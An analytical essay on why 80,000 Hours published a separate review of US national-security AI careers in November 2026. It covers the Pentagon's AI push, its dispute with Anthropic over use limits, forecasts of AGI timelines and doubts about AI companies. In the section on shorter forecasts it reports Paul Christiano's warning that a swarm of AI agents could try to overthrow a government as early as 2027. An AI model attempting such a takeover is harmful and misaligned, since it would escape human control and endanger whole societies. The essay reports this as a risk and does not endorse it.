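| Main benefits | Being in place when a policy window opens; making policies work in practice | Influence over what AI companies build; defending against misuse by others |
| Harms it emphasizes | Tying AI safety to one political camp; false reassurance; suppressing useful technology | Lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI |
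| Skills | Political and relationship skills matter as much as expertise | Less technical skill than many expect; clear writing and the ability to brief busy people |
| What applicants must accept | Uncertainty about whether their work does good | Working alongside the military and serving US interests |

Most of the harms on the June list are ones a regulator might cause, such as suppressing useful technology. That is less of a worry at the Pentagon in 2026, where the more likely mistake is deploying a system too early. The November summary includes a harm that fits defense work much better.

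The November review is mostly a more detailed version of the same view. 80,000 Hours kept its warnings and made them more prominent, so the review was not a reversal. In June, the risk at the Defense Department took up part of one line in a long list. In November, the opening summary included "a serious risk of contributing to harm", and harm came first in the list of disadvantages.

Readers considering a Pentagon job now have a fuller account of what they could achieve there than in June, when they had little more than a warning. But those considering an intelligence agency have more reason to hesitate. The June review described intelligence work as covering cybersecurity, AI power dynamics and the monitoring of dangerous uses of AI, and gave no special warning about it. In November, 80,000 Hours grouped intelligence analysis with autonomous weapons among the uses that could be most dangerous.

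A separate review also attracts people who would not have looked for one line about Defense in a longer article. 80,000 Hours will probably lead more people to consider these jobs, even if its judgment of them has hardly changed.

The benefits in the table are the main reasons 80,000 Hours gives in the summary. It also says that relatively few people in the field know the full range of risks from advanced AI, and that the work can be personally fulfilling, especially for people who want to serve their country. All of these reasons would have applied in 2024 too, so they don't explain why 80,000 Hours published the review when it did. The explanations below are inferences from events around that time, and some fit better than others.

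### The Pentagon's hurry

The January 2026 order to build an "AI-first" military came between the November 2025 guide and the June 2026 review. The order may have prompted a more cautious view of the Defense Department, though the June review doesn't mention it.

The Pentagon's recruiting shows why an adviser might have become more cautious. CDAO's *Work with Us* says of its opening for a chief AI architect, "This isn't about writing policy; it's about shipping capability." The office also describes itself as breaking down bureaucratic barriers, which might include the reviews where a safety-minded employee hoped to raise objections.

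The "War Force" of two-year recruits, which Tucker reported on at the end of June, adds more jobs of this kind. The department's AI jobs were therefore growing fastest in the work that advisers trusted least. That could explain why 80,000 Hours recommended few of these jobs but still wanted a full review on how to choose among them.

The hurry also increased the benefits of a good appointment and gave advisers more reason to write about the department. If the military adopts AI within months, the people who test it now will probably influence how the military uses it for years to come.

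### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who decides what the military may do with a commercial AI model. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude models ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. After the January order, the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use.

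Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the government to sabotage or spying. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the department's classified network. OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, but it let the department use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic went to court in March.

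Critics of military work immediately reacted to OpenAI's agreement. In the EA Forum discussion that Nick opened, one participant wrote that there might once have been decent arguments for working at OpenAI, but that doing so was now "close to indefensible". The participant said this was an important moment for how they saw organizations like 80,000 Hours, and hoped for public statements and clear changes of position within about a week.

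This argument was about a company, but it also bears on the Defense Department. If it is wrong to work for a supplier because of what its customer might do with the product, it is hard to see why working for the customer would be better. The critics could reply that they had other complaints about OpenAI, whose word some of them no longer trusted. They could also say that a tester at the Pentagon can try to restrain the department, whereas an OpenAI engineer who improves a model has no say over how officers use it.

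Supporters of government careers can draw the opposite lesson from the same events and see the dispute as a reason to join. Anthropic had about as much leverage as an outsider could hope for because the military already relied on its models, yet a competitor signed within hours of its refusal. A limit in a supplier's contract lasts only until another supplier offers the same service without it. Only people in government can write limits into the department's own rules, which apply to every supplier.

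The department's leaders had just insisted on fewer limits, which weakens this lesson. A junior official who proposed putting Anthropic's two restrictions into a department-wide rule would have been asking Hegseth to adopt what he had publicly rejected. She would have had a better chance with details he had not fought over, such as how often operators must check a system's output.

In CNAS (2026), published on March 20, a former chief risk officer at a national-security agency made a related argument about the word "lawful". Asking whether a use of technology is lawful is never enough, the former official argued, because lawmaking always lags behind technology, so officials should also ask whether it is wise. The former official had seen a divide between an agency and the technology industry take time to develop and time to heal. Chief risk officers are paid to ask whether a use of technology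 is wise, which is close to the work 80,000 Hours hopes its readers will do.

It is unclear whether the dispute changed 80,000 Hours' own advice. Its June recommendation was cautious, as the critics would have wanted, but it didn't tell readers to stay away. In its November summary, 80,000 Hours wrote that people in national security can push "for (or against)" specific safety features, which may reflect the dispute. By adding "or against", it acknowledged that the government's buying power can also weaken safeguards, which is how Anthropic's supporters would describe what happened in February.

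### More power over AI moves to security agencies

The government also showed in 2026 that it can stop a company from offering a model. In its review of AI security careers, 80,000 Hours recounts how the government forced Anthropic to disable its Fable model. In April, the company had voluntarily delayed the release of its newest model.

The government's power to make a company switch off a model is more direct than the influence it gets from buying software. A company that declines a contract, as Anthropic did, can keep its other customers, but it can't keep selling a model it has been made to switch off. Whoever advises on such an order therefore has more influence over a leading AI company than a contracting officer does, and may use it well or badly.

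Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, went further on November 25. He argued that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue it and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex machines. On this view, what's missing is political will. His article was mainly about how ordinary people can supply it through public pressure, since politicians fear blame for a disaster they were warned about. A Pentagon official can't create that pressure, but she may know how to use the government's powers once it exists.

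Control of AI policy has also moved closer to the intelligence agencies. On October 5, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would take over the White House's AI work, including broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Career advisers had warned that it was hard to predict which agency would be in charge. For the moment, someone with intelligence experience is better placed to work near the decisions than a year earlier. But the arrangement could end with the next change of personnel, so it is a poor reason to begin a ten-year career.

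Executive Order 14409, on testing advanced models, may create jobs that advisers could recommend more readily. According to a proposal on the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, nobody with the right technical expertise is in a position to catch errors, and the order creates "trusted partners" without established criteria for who can be one.

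Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose some of its federally funded research centers as outside assessors of the standards for testing advanced models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A researcher at one of those centers would check the tests used to decide which models count as dangerous, and would not work on putting weapons into service. The government may not have adopted any of this, but the proposal shows how AI safety work could grow inside institutions that depend on the Defense Department.

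Horizon Launchpad lists the NSA among the government offices responsible for AI security. The NSA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. The June review warned about one and did not mention the other, which left NSA applicants without clear advice. A single review of national security removes that problem.

### Officials who share the concern

Someone concerned about AI safety who entered a defense or national-security job in 2026 might find more sympathetic colleagues than a newcomer in 2019. On September 2, DiMolfetta (2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*) reported that dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the survey's respondents were current or former Defense Department personnel.

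A count of dozens doesn't show how common the view is, and officials who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Still, the result suggests that someone who raises loss of control at the Pentagon won't always be the first to mention it. This is compatible with the disadvantage 80,000 Hours listed in November, that there may be no one else in the office whose main motivation is AI safety, because a colonel can think the risk is 10% and still have joined the Army for other reasons.

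Washington's defense think tanks had also taken up the subject. CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (March 24, 2026) treats alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, as a national-security challenge. It describes the promise of advanced models for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning, and notes that the Chinese military wants to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems. An analyst who wants a general to take misaligned AI seriously can now cite a source the general already reads. Open Philanthropy has funded CNAS, so the paper isn't wholly independent evidence that the idea has spread beyond the AI safety community.

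AI safety organizations also wanted national-security expertise. Palisade Research advertised for a national-security expert with a background in intelligence, defense, regulation or academic work. Candidates needed to understand matters such as how the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, is written and how the Department of War makes recommendations to the president. Palisade acknowledged in the advertisement that many people in national security don't see themselves as making policy, because they supply analysis or carry out decisions.

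Advisers now see a defense job as more useful career capital because the AI safety field has grown. A former analyst can take what she learned to a nonprofit that works to reduce loss-of-control risk, an option that used to be rarer. The field's growth doesn't make the defense job itself any less harmful, so it mainly strengthens the case for posts that are harmless but dull.

### Shorter forecasts

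80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) and the posts published with it describe how the leaders of AI companies came to expect AGI sooner. In autumn 2024 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI could be as little as ten years away. By January 2025 his estimate was three to five years, and in June 2026 he said only a few years were left. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI, and by July 2026 he was talking about already being in the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or prediction.

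80,000 Hours thinks these executives are too optimistic about the speed of progress, but it sees a serious argument for AGI by 2030 and a better than even chance of it by 2035. Other evidence from 2026 also suggested that progress was fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work.

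Paul Christiano's warning in November carried particular weight because he helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, led safety work at the government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures he predicted much faster progress in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. He warned that a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He thought the world should probably slow down now.

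Shorter forecasts would be an odd reason to recommend national-security jobs, since the November review lists slow entry as a problem. A Horizon fellow who starts a one-year term in summer 2027 would finish in summer 2028, which by Christiano's account is in the middle of the fastest AI progress. A civilian who applies directly for a cleared job might not start any sooner.

The 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours said that some investment in career capital was often worthwhile unless a reader was highly confident that AGI was fairly likely by 2027 or earlier. In late 2025 that exception covered few people. By the end of 2026, 80,000 Hours was reporting that many technical staff at AI companies thought AI could take over AI research as early as 2027. That forecast doesn't meet the guide's exception, because it concerns AI research rather than AGI and treats 2027 as possible rather than fairly likely.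 Still, readers who share it have much less time to build career capital than the guide assumed.

The timing works better for people who already work in national security. A captain, contractor or analyst who already has a clearance could move to an AI testing office within months, so shorter forecasts are a reason for them to move soon. If 80,000 Hours hoped to reach these people in November, a separate review was a sensible way to do it, because they have no reason to read a general guide to entering government.

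Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, responded to the same urgency differently. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there may be much less time than he had thought. He considered the neglected work to be mostly outside government, in organizations that could evaluate advanced models, investigate AI incidents and check companies' safety claims. He compared them with the bodies that investigate plane crashes and inspect nuclear plants. "Most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist," he said, and many of these projects lack founders. A new organization can start work without a clearance, which matters more as the expected time gets shorter. But it will have to earn the trust that a government office gets from its legal powers.

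### Less confidence in AI companies

In 2023, 80,000 Hours rated a policy job at a leading AI company above a similarly senior one in Washington. By 2026 it was much less enthusiastic about many jobs at AI companies. Rob Wiblin asked all staff at these companies to reassess whether their role was still their best opportunity for impact, and to move if it wasn't. In his summary on the 80,000 Hours site, he wrote that helping to advance capabilities looked worse than before, purely commercial work needed less and less help, and new opportunities had appeared outside the companies.

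In another episode he described a month of scandals. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers on evidence he considered weak or nonexistent. Google DeepMind had its staff sign contracts that barred them for life from criticizing anything Google does. Anthropic had promoted a federal bill that, in his view, would make dangerous training harder to stop.

This lowers the value of the main alternative to government for technically skilled Americans, which makes a national-security job look better by comparison. But Wiblin doesn't suggest the Pentagon as a destination in his summaries. Many AI company employees aren't American citizens and couldn't get a clearance. The two kinds of employer are also less separate than they seemed in 2023, and an engineer who leaves OpenAI for the Defense Department may be going to work for one of OpenAI's customers. Meta opened its Llama models to the US military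 in late 2024, and a contractor built a version called Defense Llama, trained on military doctrine and the laws of war. Its developers claimed that it could answer questions about how an adversary would plan an attack on an American base.

Wiblin also encouraged company staff to object openly, because companies compete fiercely for talent and need to be seen as ethical. That strategy works less well in national security. The Pentagon needs engineers too, but it can classify the subject of a complaint, and its staff can't take concerns to a journalist as easily.

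Objecting has also become riskier. In *The Censorship Machine* (August 2026), Curlee argued that a campaign of public retaliation, combined with personal incentives, had taught current and former public servants in national security to stay silent. If Curlee is right, recruits have less protection than the usual advice about internal complaints and resignation assumes, and they may not be free to speak even after leaving. The November summary warns only that many of these jobs limit "lifestyle and personal expression", which sounds milder than the problem Curlee describes.

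### A larger organization with more to publish

There is also a mundane explanation. 80,000 Hours reported in an autumn 2026 job advertisement that it had nearly doubled in size since mid-2025, and over the same period it was replacing broad advice on AI policy with narrower reviews. Its older article on US AI policy now refers readers to the November 2025 guide, which 80,000 Hours calls its most up-to-date and comprehensive analysis. By October 2026 it also had a review of policy research, and its national-security review links to others on AI policy in government, technical governance and AI security.

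National security was an obvious gap in that series. The general review had room for only one line on the Defense Department, and that line left questions unanswered. More staff and a plan to cover the field in sections would probably have led to a national-security review eventually, even without the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

This explanation fits the text of the review better than the others, since none of the reasons in the review's summary depends on the events of 2026. Those events may still have affected when the review was published. 80,000 Hours was also publishing a lot of new material that autumn in response to the Hugging Face hacks and the sudden public interest in existential risk. The review's date isn't evidence that the Pentagon had become a better place to work since June.
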